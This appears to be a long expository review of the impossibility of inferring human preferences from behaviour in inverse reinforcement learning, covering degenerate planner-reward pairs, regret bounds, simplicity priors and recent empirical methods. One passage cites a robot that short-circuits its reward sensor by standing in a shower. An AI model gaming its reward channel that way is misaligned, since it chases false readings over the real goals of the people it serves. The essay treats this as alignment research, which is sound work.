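Suppose someone chooses each evening whether to set an alarm for early or late, and each morning whether to get up early or late. They always set the alarm for early and always get up late. Neither choice affects what they can choose next. Most people would say this person wants to get up early and gives in when the alarm rings. The first row of the table shows this interpretation, but the other rows fit the behaviour equally well.

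| Planner | Evening reward (early, late) | Morning reward (early, late) | Best policy by this reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action in the evening, the worst in the morning | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Early, early |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Early, late |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Late, early |
| Picks the worst action in the evening, the best in the morning | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Late, late |

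Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle rows degenerate. The indifferent planner always produces π, and its reward function is zero everywhere. The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, argmaxₐ R(s, a). Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function is −R_π.

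The last row comes from the first by a rule that works for any pair. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Two minus signs cancel, which gives

−p(−R) = p(R)

Reversing both what a person wants and how they pursue it leaves their behaviour unchanged. In this case, the reversal describes a plausible person, who likes lying in but keeps making the mistake of setting the alarm.

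All five pairs predict the same behaviour, but every possible policy is optimal under at least one of their reward functions. These reward functions are not equally dangerous to maximise. A system that maximised R_π would copy the person and leave them no worse off than before, while one that maximised −R_π would undo everything they did.

Less artificial planner-reward pairs can disagree just as badly. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes someone who drinks coffee every day. A system might infer that this person would rather not drink it and does so only because they can't wake up otherwise. A system might also infer that everyone who abstains from heroin is making a mistake, because people who try it go on to act as if they want it. With a suitable error model, this second theory predicts people's behaviour as well as the ordinary view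 does.

### How much a wrong choice can cost

A system that does not know which reward function is right might look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a limit on this for a related problem, where a robot's reward sensor may be faulty. In the paper's example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives the highest possible reading. If the sensor could be wrong in any way, the robot can't tell whether the shower's reward is false or the shower is truly good and the reward for baking cakes is false.

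Their proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which the true rewards are reversed and the sensor's errors compensate, so that the robot sees the same readings. For a person, −R and −p play these two roles. Let V_R(π) now be the value, by R, of the policy π that the system follows, and add its regret under R to its regret under −R:

(max V_R − V_R(π)) + (V_R(π) − min V_R) = max V_R − min V_R

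The system's own policy drops out. The sum is the regret of the worst possible policy under R, and the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. Choosing the R with the widest gap between best and worst gives the theorem:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

So whatever the system does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour gives it at least half the maximum possible regret. In the alarm example, the maximum regret is 4 a day, which occurs when both choices made are worth −1 and both alternatives are worth 1. A system that always makes the same choices risks a regret of 4, but one that tosses a coin for each decision limits its expected regret to 2, and no policy can guarantee less.

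*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar theorem about the proportion of attainable value that a policy loses. In its example, an agent knows that one of two states is valuable but not which one. It can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the value whichever state is valuable. The theorem applies whenever the agent has a meaningful choice to make.

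Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal" in their introduction, but their bound guarantees only half the maximum. It is also a worst case over every possible reward function, including many that nobody would attribute to a person. Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, because if every kind of error is possible, the robot's observations have no connection with the truth. They take this as a reason to state precisely which errors are possible. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, thought that extending the theorem from sensors to planners took little work, and advised them to put more emphasis on simplicity, where their contribution was new.

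### More environments do not help

Rerouting the walker's paths exposed the wrong reward functions, and Amin and Singh showed that a few well-chosen environments can identify an optimal agent's rewards. Both methods require knowing the planner. If the planner is unknown, an observer who has watched someone in ten environments can treat those ten as one large environment whose state records where the person is, and Theorem 1 then applies to it.

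The observer can rule out the greedy pair by requiring the same reward function in every environment, since someone who turned right before the rerouting and left afterwards can't simply like right turns. But a zero reward function with an indifferent planner still fits the behaviour in any number of environments, and so does the reversed pair, because (−p)(−R) and p(R) are the same policy in each of them.

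The problem looks the same in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, a Bayesian learner averages over planners:

P(π|R) = Σ_p P(π|R, p) P(p)

The last factor is the learner's prior belief about planners, and the sum can't be calculated without it. Suppose a learner considers only R_π and −R_π, thinks them equally likely, and gives the greedy planner a probability of 90% and the anti-greedy planner 10%. The odds in favour of R_π are nine to one after the first observation and still nine to one after a million, because R_π with the greedy planner and −R_π with the anti-greedy planner both predict every observation perfectly.

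Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of David Hume's is-ought gap, the principle that facts about what is cannot alone establish what ought to be. They treat behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is loose, because what someone wants, such as to visit a lake, is also a fact about them. It fits the planner better, since calling a lie-in a mistake means judging what the person ought to have done.

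### Adding a preference for simplicity

Results of this kind often cause few problems in practice. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, but if the points lie on a straight line, people expect the next one to lie on it too, because they prefer the simplest explanation that fits (Occam's razor). A learner could likewise choose the simplest combination of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour.

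Kolmogorov complexity is the standard way to make this precise. The complexity K of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list itself can print them. A simplicity prior gives an object a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves the probability.

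Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible, because a few short additions turn a program for any compatible pair into a program for a degenerate one.

| Starting from | We can make | By adding code that |
|---|---|---|
| A pair (p, R) | The policy π | Runs p on R |
| The policy π | The indifferent planner | Ignores its input and returns π |
| Any planner | A pair with zero reward | Attaches a zero |
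| The policy π | The reward function R_π | Returns 1 if an action matches π and 0 if not |
| Any reward function | A pair with the greedy planner | Loops over the actions and keeps the best |
| A pair (p, R) | The reversed pair (−p, −R) | Inserts two minus signs |

Let c be the most that any of the required combinations adds to the complexity of a pair. Then, for every compatible pair (p, R),

K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

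and the same holds for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Since this includes the simplest compatible pair of all, each degenerate pair is within c bits of the minimum. For the reversed pair, the difference is at most c in either direction, because reversing it again restores the original:

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c

The greedy pair represents the theory that people are fully rational and want to do exactly what they do. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that a superintelligent AI could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still reach this conclusion. He adds that the AI "would not be wrong", because he thinks that when we attribute preferences to someone, we are interpreting them, not stating a fact about the world.

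### How close is close?

The larger c is, the weaker these results are. If c were 20 bits, a degenerate pair could still be a million times less probable than the simplest pair. The NIPS reviewer raised a similar objection to an earlier version of the proof, saying that a large constant would make the result much less impressive, and asked for an upper limit on it. The published paper gives no upper limit and calls a language reasonable if c is "intuitively low enough".

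A strict simplicity prior might heavily favour the pair that people would accept as a reasonable account of someone over the degenerate pairs, if that pair happened to be the simplest. It would do less to distinguish the reasonable pair from its reverse, in which the reward is negated and the planner minimises it. Writing a program to minimise a function takes no more code than writing one to maximise it, so which of the two pairs is shorter may depend only on how a programming language treats minus signs.

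Armstrong and Mindermann accept that complexity depends on the language. One could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair requires an extremely long program. Complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but this constant can be arbitrarily large.

In most applications the choice of language soon stops mattering, because wrong theories make wrong predictions and enough data outweigh any initial advantage the language gives them. Compatible pairs never make a wrong prediction, so any advantage the language gives one pair over another is permanent. Anyone who chose a language to make the reasonable pair short would be assuming the answer.

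It is unclear whether the result extends beyond Kolmogorov complexity. Machine-learning systems generally discourage complicated solutions in other ways, known as regularisation. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, says in an introduction to Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that the proof does not clearly generalise to regularisation, though he takes it as a sign that this would not be enough either.

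### The conjecture

To show that simplicity leads a learner to the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture this but do not prove it. By "reasonable" they mean compatible with human judgements about rationality, and they note that a formal definition would probably already solve the problem. The version sent to reviewers assumed the extra complexity. The same reviewer at first called this a strong and unjustified assumption, but raised the paper's score after reading the reply.

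Armstrong and Mindermann offer three arguments in the published paper, one of which is that a reasonable pair contains an enormous amount of detail about people's errors. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, it gives, for every state, a figure for how far the person falls short of the best policy. These figures are trivial for the degenerate pairs. They are zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and 1 at every step for the anti-greedy pair.

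Another argument is that judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A 1974 study used the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break the standard rules of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of them. The order of survey questions can also alter what people say about their own values. A particular pair of planner and reward function judged reasonable would therefore include information about the judge that is not in the behaviour.

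Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this evidence, though not proof, that no simple way exists.

*Preferences and biases, the information argument* reduces the case to the claim that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does. That may be true without settling the question, because the reasonable pair has to be compared with the shortest program that produces the person's behaviour, and that program could itself consist of a planner and a reward function.

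A table of a traditional chess program's moves in every possible position would be far too long to write down. The shortest description of its play may well be the program itself, with a search routine and a separate function for scoring positions. The moves alone do not contain this split, and it might be very hard to discover by watching games. But including the split adds nothing to the shortest description, which already contains it. If people worked the same way, all three arguments would still hold and the conjecture would be false.

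Defenders of the conjecture can answer that people probably do not work like this. If n different pairs of similar length produce the same behaviour, picking out the reasonable one takes log₂ n extra bits, and n may be very large for a brain that nobody designed in two parts. This is plausible, but no one can check it by calculation, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The conjecture remains an informed guess, but the result about reversed pairs does not depend on it.

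### Would the same argument undermine physics?

Critics also object that the same reasoning would imply that simplicity cannot help physicists find the laws of nature, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, much as IRL divides behaviour into a planner and a reward function. This division also has degenerate versions. The universe might have started empty, under a law that lists everything that will ever happen, or the initial conditions might contain the whole of history, with a law that does nothing. A little extra code turns the true laws and initial conditions into either of these. The true laws are also complicated, they contain information that history alone does not, and centuries of research have not fully uncovered them.

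Armstrong's answer, in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, is that physicists can afford to be wrong about such things. He imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour either theory over the other, because they make the same predictions, and for the same reason anyone could use the angel theory in place of Einstein's. Two sets of preferences that predict the same behaviour are different, because a system that maximised one would do very different things from a system that maximised the other. (A commenter adds that even the angels would matter to someone who cared about angels.)

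This is only a partial answer, because physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances. The law that lists all of history would predict the same tides even if the Moon were twice as heavy. Physicists can set up new initial conditions in a laboratory and observe what happens, but an experimenter can't similarly give a person a known reward function and observe how their planner responds to it. Paying someone to win a game comes close, but only if we assume that they want the money.

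The comparison with physics therefore weakens the arguments for the conjecture, since similar arguments about physics would persuade few people. It does not affect the theorem or the results about degenerate pairs.

### Requiring behaviour to be effective

Several people have proposed ruling out degenerate pairs directly. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggests requiring that the person be much better than chance at achieving R and that the planner be quick to compute.

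In the alarm example, requiring effectiveness removes the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs, but it also removes the intuitive pair, the one most people would choose. Under the intuitive pair's reward function, the person earns 1 a day, for setting the alarm, and someone who tossed a coin for each decision would also average 1 a day. Only the greedy pair remains. The intuitive pair would do better in a fuller record, where the person also eats when hungry and stops at red lights. But the greedy pair would still score perfectly, so the more weight a learner gives to effectiveness, the more it favours the theory that people never make mistakes.

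The commenter also noticed that the search tends to find simple by-products of behaviour, such as maximising entropy (roughly, physical disorder), which people increase whatever they do. Another participant raised the opposite worry. If human actions make a terrible future more likely than random actions would, a system that assumes people are effective would have to conclude that they want that future.

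A comment on *Reward learning summary* proposes a related idea, an "evolutionary prior". It scores each planner by the average reward it would earn if its reward function were picked at random, and treats planners with higher scores as more likely to exist. This breaks the tie between p and −p. Suppose each reward in the alarm example is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The greedy planner then earns 0.67 a day on average, the anti-greedy planner −0.67, and the indifferent planner 0. But the planner that gives in every morning also scores 0, because it loses in the morning what it gains in the evening, so the prior again favours the greedy planner.

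A more careful version would explain biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited computing power in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this could in theory provide a prior over human planners. They object that it would be extremely hard to carry out and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Requiring planners to be fast

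In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures of complexity that count running time as well as length. One of them adds the logarithm of the time t that a pair takes to produce an action:

length of p + length of R + log t

This makes no difference to the indifferent planner, because it takes about as long to run as π itself. The greedy planner is slower, because it has to run π once for every possible action to find out which one earns the reward. With 1,000 actions, it is about a thousand times slower, but that adds only about ten bits on this measure.

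A stricter measure adds t itself, so the delay adds far more to the total. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the delay with a planner that reads the source code of its reward function. If the code has the form "1 for whatever π does", the planner runs π once and stops. They only sketch the proof, and letting the planner read code changes the problem, since their original planners could not. For the greedy pair, this result is therefore weaker than the one about length, but the indifferent pair doesn't need a planner that reads code.

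Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because the greedy planner and the zero reward function are each as simple as possible. A mixture could satisfy a requirement that the two be about equally complex. For example, the person might follow a fixed habit with zero reward in the evening and greedily pursue a reward for staying in bed in the morning. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most suggestions of this kind come from a wish to escape the theorem rather than from any principled understanding of planners and rewards.

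### Ruling out bad reward functions one at a time

A commenter on Armstrong's post thinks a single example is enough to reject both the anti-rational theory and the zero reward function. He once used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. The anti-rational theory implies that he wanted to stab himself, and the zero reward function implies that he didn't care.

Armstrong agrees that any particular bad reward function is easy to reject. A researcher can rule out all the standard examples by stating that people have preferences, that they are neither always rational nor always anti-rational, and that some particular apparent preference is genuine. But a great many other reward functions remain, and he expects many of them to be simpler than the right one. He argues that anyone who added enough statements to exclude them all would have written the right reward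 function by hand. The commenter replies that each test excludes large numbers of reward functions at once, so the harmful ones must make up a much smaller share of those left.

Both can be right, depending on how much simpler the wrong answers are. If the reasonable pair is d bits longer than the simplest compatible pair, up to roughly 2^d others may come before it in order of simplicity, and singling it out takes about d bits of information. A test that rejects 99.9% of the candidates supplies about ten bits. Three such tests might be enough if d is 30, but if d is a million it would take about 100,000, each rejecting 99.9% of the candidates that remained after the others. Nobody knows how large d is, and that question is the conjecture in another form.

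Another commenter proposes looking for behaviour that defeats itself. Suppose someone trades an apple and an egg for a book, the book for a coat, and the coat for an apple. They are back where they started, minus an egg. If they value eggs and, as the commenter notes, trading has no value in itself, at least one of these trades looks like a mistake, whatever else they want. But someone who enjoys haggling may be happy to give up an egg for the pleasure of making three trades, so the behaviour alone doesn't establish an error.

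Armstrong did not give up on IRL after these exchanges. He told one critic that he wanted to make it work and to get around the impossibility result he had found.

### Evidence from inside the brain

Theorem 1 concerns what can be learned from a policy, but two minds with the same policy can work differently inside. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a full house, a very strong hand. Only one hand could beat it, but her opponent has been playing as if he has it. She calls, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, instead of folding.

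She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be in love with her opponent, want him to win, and believe from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and the call fits both. Someone who could read the algorithm in her head might be able to tell which is true, because one algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%.

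This limits the theorem. Armstrong's post claims that once we know someone's policy, observing them can teach us nothing more, even if we include their brain wiring, but the appendix concedes that the wiring could teach us more. However, the poker example works because the steps of the algorithm have labels such as "chance of winning". Neurons have no such labels, so an observer would need a theory of what brain states mean to say that some pattern of activity represents winning. Watching the player in other games would also help, for example when she already knew her opponent's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that anyone who draws the obvious conclusion from such games is already making many normative assumptions.

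The same difficulty applies to what people say about themselves, because speaking is an action and so already part of the policy. If the person with the alarm complains every day about getting up late, all five explanations can account for the complaint. Most listeners would take it as good evidence that the person wants to get up early, but a learner can treat it as evidence only by assuming that people are usually sincere and know what they want.

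### How people infer each other's preferences

The theorem also applies to people, yet people constantly judge what others want and what mistakes others make, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, beyond a preference for simplicity, people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Such judgements feel easy, but so do ordinary social skills, which are very hard to write as an algorithm.

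Agreement does not show that the shared assumptions are correct, and it may be limited to people who are alike. One commenter on Armstrong's post thinks that people read each other well mainly because they spend their time among others like themselves, and that random pairs of people would mostly find each other puzzling. But people can read each other to some extent, which suggests that a learner could too, if someone can identify the assumptions and build them in.

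## Ways of supplying the missing assumptions, and how they have fared

Researchers have tried to supply the missing assumptions by giving the learner examples of behaviour whose purpose they already know, limits on how badly people choose, and more realistic models of how people plan. Others propose deliberate tests, or explicit rules about what counts as a mistake. These approaches all use information beyond the observed behaviour, so they do not contradict the impossibility theorem. That information can be wrong, and behaviour may not reveal the error.

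### Learning how people plan

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that allows only for random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that knew people tend to underestimate how long tasks take could infer that the student wanted to finish earlier. But nobody has a complete list of such biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data.

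A neural network models how the person plans. It takes a map of the environment and a reward function and returns a policy, and its structure includes a rough version of the Bellman recursion. The algorithm can hold the reward function fixed and adjust the network until its policy matches the person's, or hold the network fixed and adjust the reward function.

Shah and colleagues tested two methods that both assume a person plans in the same way in similar environments. The first also assumes that the researchers know what the person wants in some tasks. It uses those tasks to train a neural network to model how the person plans, then uses the network to infer rewards in the other tasks. The second has no known rewards and assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the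 person's behaviour.

The tests used twelve kinds of simulated people on 14 × 14 grids, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Six kinds acted without noise: an optimal planner, Naive and Sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, one who was too confident that moves would go as planned, and one who was not confident enough. The other six were the same types with Boltzmann noise added. Each learning method received 8,000 policies, and the one with known rewards was also given the reward functions behind 7,000 of them. The score is the true reward earned by planning optimally with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

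| Method | Average for people without noise | Average for people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |
| Neural planner, assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Neural planner, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Neural planner, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |

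When all the methods used the same kind of network, learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the available reward, and the learned planners recovered 86–89%. The exact planner also did better with all five biased demonstrators who acted without noise.

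Their conclusion does not hold for people who make random errors. The exact planner recovered only 8.7% of the reward for a Boltzmann-rational person, and over all twelve kinds of people it did worse than both learned planners. The comparison did not include an exact planner that allowed for random errors, so it does not show whether learning the biases is still worthwhile when the alternative is a good model of those errors.

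The same experiments also show that predictive accuracy is a poor guide to how well a method has learned the rewards. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on optimal agents, the second method recovered just 2.6% of the reward on average. Yet this version was the best at predicting an optimal demonstrator's actions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. It predicted 72.4% of them, compared with 63.6% for the version with the initial training and 25.7% for the exact planner. These prediction rates are all fairly low, partly because a square often has several equally good actions. Choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing a nearly useless reward function over one that recovered 98.1% of the reward.

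Known rewards prevent this only if they are correct. If the researchers gave every known reward the wrong sign, an algorithm could learn the reversed planner and infer reversed rewards in all the remaining tasks, while predicting behaviour just as well.

### Going straight from behaviour to reward

*Supervised Reward Inference* also starts from tasks with known rewards but does not model the planner. It trains a network to look at someone's behaviour τ and predict the reward of any state s, by minimising the average squared error

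E[(g(s, f(τ)) − R(s))²]

Here f turns the behaviour into a summary of the task, and g predicts the reward from that summary. The behaviour can be an attempt at the task or something else, such as a gesture towards an object that the person wants moved.

The paper proves that the method is Bayes-optimal in the limit of unlimited data, so no other method does better on average from the same observed behaviour. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough, that training finds the best fit, and that behaviour comes from the same distribution in training and in use. The average minimises squared error, so the network learns the average reward function of everyone who behaves in a given way. Since a return is a sum of rewards, the best policy for this average reward function also earns the most on average across those people.

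This guarantee can hold even when the behaviour provides no useful information. For example, some people set an early alarm and get up late. If half of those in the training data wanted to get up early and half wanted to lie in, their rewards would cancel out and the learner would infer that neither choice matters. If 90% wanted to get up early, the learner would recommend it to all of them and be wrong about one in ten. The labels serve the same purpose as a prior over planners does for a Bayesian learner.

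With good labels, the method works well in simulations of a robot arm from Meta-World, a standard collection of manipulation tasks. The learner trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In one test, the robot had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal without touching the object. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that assume the demonstrator is doing the task made no progress.

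Systematic errors did less harm than random ones, provided that different goals still led to different behaviour. For example, if a demonstrator always reaches for the mirror image of the goal, a learner that has seen enough labelled examples can work out exactly where the goal is. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method came close to the maximum score for every kind of person and always matched or beat their method with known rewards. The paper suggests that learning a planner and then inverting it was what limited the earlier method. If so, the 2019 result shows the limits of one kind of network more than the difficulty of learning about biases.

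The method's drawback is its need for labels. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the robot closed 50% of the distance when it only had to reach a point, and 2% when it had to move an object. When the labelled states did not cover everywhere the robot might go, the inferred rewards sometimes had false peaks that it could exploit. All the labels came from a simulator, and the paper leaves the use of estimated rewards to future work.

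A simulator can supply the reward for moving a block, but to label a career, someone would already have to know how good it was for the person. Researchers could collect labels from games played for money and apply the results to pensions. Even if the players wanted the money, doing so would assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes in a short game as in planning for retirement.

### Saying only how far people fall short

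Judging roughly how good someone's choices are takes less knowledge than saying what they want. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. Setting this limit is a judgement about quality, as ranking demonstrations is, but it also works when several people are equally good at different things.

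Let d be the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each action in each state, and r · d its average reward. If demonstrator k falls short by at most εₖ, the true reward function must satisfy

(highest possible r · d) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ

The method keeps every reward function that satisfies this for all the demonstrators, so another demonstrator can only narrow the set or leave it unchanged. The paper proves two results about how close the remaining reward functions are to making the truly optimal behaviour, d⋆, optimal. By any of them, d⋆ falls short by at most

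‖d − d⋆‖₁ + ε

where d is any mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour, ε is the same mixture of their limits, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. This is useful if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal. The other result does not need that. It requires the demonstrators to be varied enough that, for every badly wrong reward function, at least one of them would exceed their limit.

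On a grid with twenty portals, each simulated demonstrator knew where one portal led and ignored the rest, so none came close to the best routes. Going from one demonstrator to twenty reduced the optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward function from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to the actions people take often, and most of these demonstrators took longer routes than necessary.

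The researchers also tried the method on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and gave dummy answers for the other four. The resulting model preferred a correct response to one with a mistake 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy.

Behaviour can never show that the declared limits are wrong, because a reward function that gives the same amount to everything makes every policy optimal and so satisfies any limits. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues avoid choosing this reward function by selecting the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy they believe is worse, such as acting at random, which adds a second judgement. They concede that the limits may be unknown in practice and suggest tightening them gradually while monitoring performance, but measuring performance again requires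 a standard of success.

If the person who saved 5% of their income is impatient, they lose 0.019 on the earlier utility scale by not saving at the best rate. If they are too cautious, they lose 0.008. A limit of 0.02 allows both explanations, while a limit of 0.01 rules out impatience. Whether a system could ever advise them to save more would then depend on the limit, although the bank statements would be the same.

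### Looking only so far ahead

Another approach is to make the behavioural model more realistic. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assume that people look only a limited number of steps ahead and that this number changes with the situation. They train one policy for each of several planning depths h, all with the same reward function, and combine them as

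π(a|s) = Σₕ p(h|s) πʰ(a|s)

where p(h|s) is the weight given to depth h in state s. The algorithm learns the shared reward and the policies first, then fits the weights to people's choices.

They tested this on people, which most work in this area does not do. In one task, 52 participants crossed a simulated road on foot, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often participants took each model's most likely action in episodes held out of the training data.

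| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limited foresight accounts for most of the improvement in the first task, and letting the depth vary accounts for most of it in the second. Direct imitation still predicted people's behaviour better than the model did in both tasks, and a simple rule based on the time left before a collision also did better on the highway. People may plan as the model assumes, but prediction alone does not require a reward function.

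Using the better model of foresight also changed the inferred rewards little more than rerunning either method from a different starting point. The reward functions from the new and standard methods had a correlation of 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task, while repeated runs of the same method had correlations of 0.80 to 0.88. The experiment measured imitation and did not test whether either reward function matched what the participants wanted.

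Some outside evidence suggests that the inferred depths reflect something real about the participants. In the crossing task, depths varied less for participants who reported more anxiety, though the link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for performance. In the overtaking task, the change in depth near another car was related to impulsivity, but estimates of that change agreed only weakly between repeated training runs. Kim, Jeong and colleagues suggest that a stronger test would be to put the same person under time pressure and see whether the inferred depth changes.

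### People who are still learning what they like

Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, and a recommender that gives those early choices the same weight as later ones will misjudge their taste for a while. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove how much an observer can learn when the person being observed is still learning what they like.

The first case is a person whose average shortfall shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well as this person by always assuming that the person's last choice was the best one, which amounts to imitation with a short delay. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's total shortfall after T choices is f(T), the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 + f(T). The observer can't learn how the other options compare, because someone who watches only thrillers might dislike comedies or might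 enjoy them just as much. For any method of guessing the rewards, there is a person about whom its guesses never improve.

The results are better for someone who chooses with Boltzmann noise and whose estimates of the rewards approach the true ones. The observer treats all the choices so far as if they came from one fixed policy, and estimates the difference between two options as

(1/β) log(number of times a / number of times b)

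Suppose a thriller is worth 1 more than a comedy and β = 1, so someone who knows their own taste picks thrillers 73% of the time. If they choose at random for the first 30 evenings and know their taste from then on, the observer's estimate of the difference will typically be 0.89 after 300 evenings and 0.99 after 3,000. The paper proves that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero as long as the person's own errors do and they keep choosing every option often enough. It has no experiments, and similar guarantees for two other measures of success are only conjectured.

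The guarantee depends on people eventually discovering what is good for them. An observer may be able to tell from their choices that they have settled into a pattern, but not that the pattern is good for them.

### Testing for a bias

A person with confirmation bias may never learn the truth, because they discount evidence against what they already believe. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer could detect this bias. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail at unknown rates. The user learns from each outcome but may misperceive it, and the observer sees only the choices.

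In the simplest case, the user registers a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, whatever they believe. An option with a true success rate μ then seems to have a rate of

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

A diner who enjoys one restaurant on 20% of visits and another on 60%, but remembers half of the bad meals as good, will think the rates are 60% and 80%. An unbiased diner whose true rates were 60% and 80% would make the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method using only the choices can identify the biased diner better than guessing. In their simulations, trained classifiers were right 50.0% of the time.

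This result also depends on the observer not knowing how good the meals were, because an observer who knew could tell the diners apart. This bias does little damage, because the diner still ranks the restaurants correctly. The ranking reverses only if v is greater than u, meaning that a bad meal is more likely than a good one to register as good.

Confirmation bias does more damage. In the paper's model, the more someone expects an option to succeed, the less likely they are to register a failure, so they may stay with a worse option forever. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices. No one yet knows whether an observer could identify this bias from choices alone.

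An observer who can change the outcomes can identify a user's bias. If an option suddenly starts failing every time, an unbiased user soon gives it up, while a user who hardly registers failures keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can tell the two apart with any required reliability after a finite run of failures, provided that the biased user is confident enough at the start. In one example, their formula gave a safe length of 260 rounds, but the simulations needed only 16 if the observer also controlled the user's choices, and 27 if the user chose freely.

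Those figures are for an extreme bias, in which the user registers about one failure in 3,600 at the start of the test. The test also detected much weaker biases, though the weakest took more than 600 rounds to detect or were not detected at all. Some unchanging biases remain hidden even with intervention. For example, a user who overlooks half of their successes but notices every failure will respond to forced failures just like an unbiased user for whom success is rarer.

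The test also assumes that the user wants to succeed. Someone who keeps going to a restaurant after 16 bad meals may be unable to see that the food is bad, or may be in love with the waiter. Whoever runs the test has to rule out the second explanation in advance. Biechy and colleagues have no data from people and say that even 16 failures in a row would be too disruptive in practice. They would prohibit fabricated outcomes and limit such tests to low-stakes settings where people have consented.

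### Treating regret as a sign of error

All these methods still require someone to decide what counts as success or as a mistake. Armstrong has proposed making such decisions explicit. He suggests, for example, treating a person's regret as evidence that they made a mistake.

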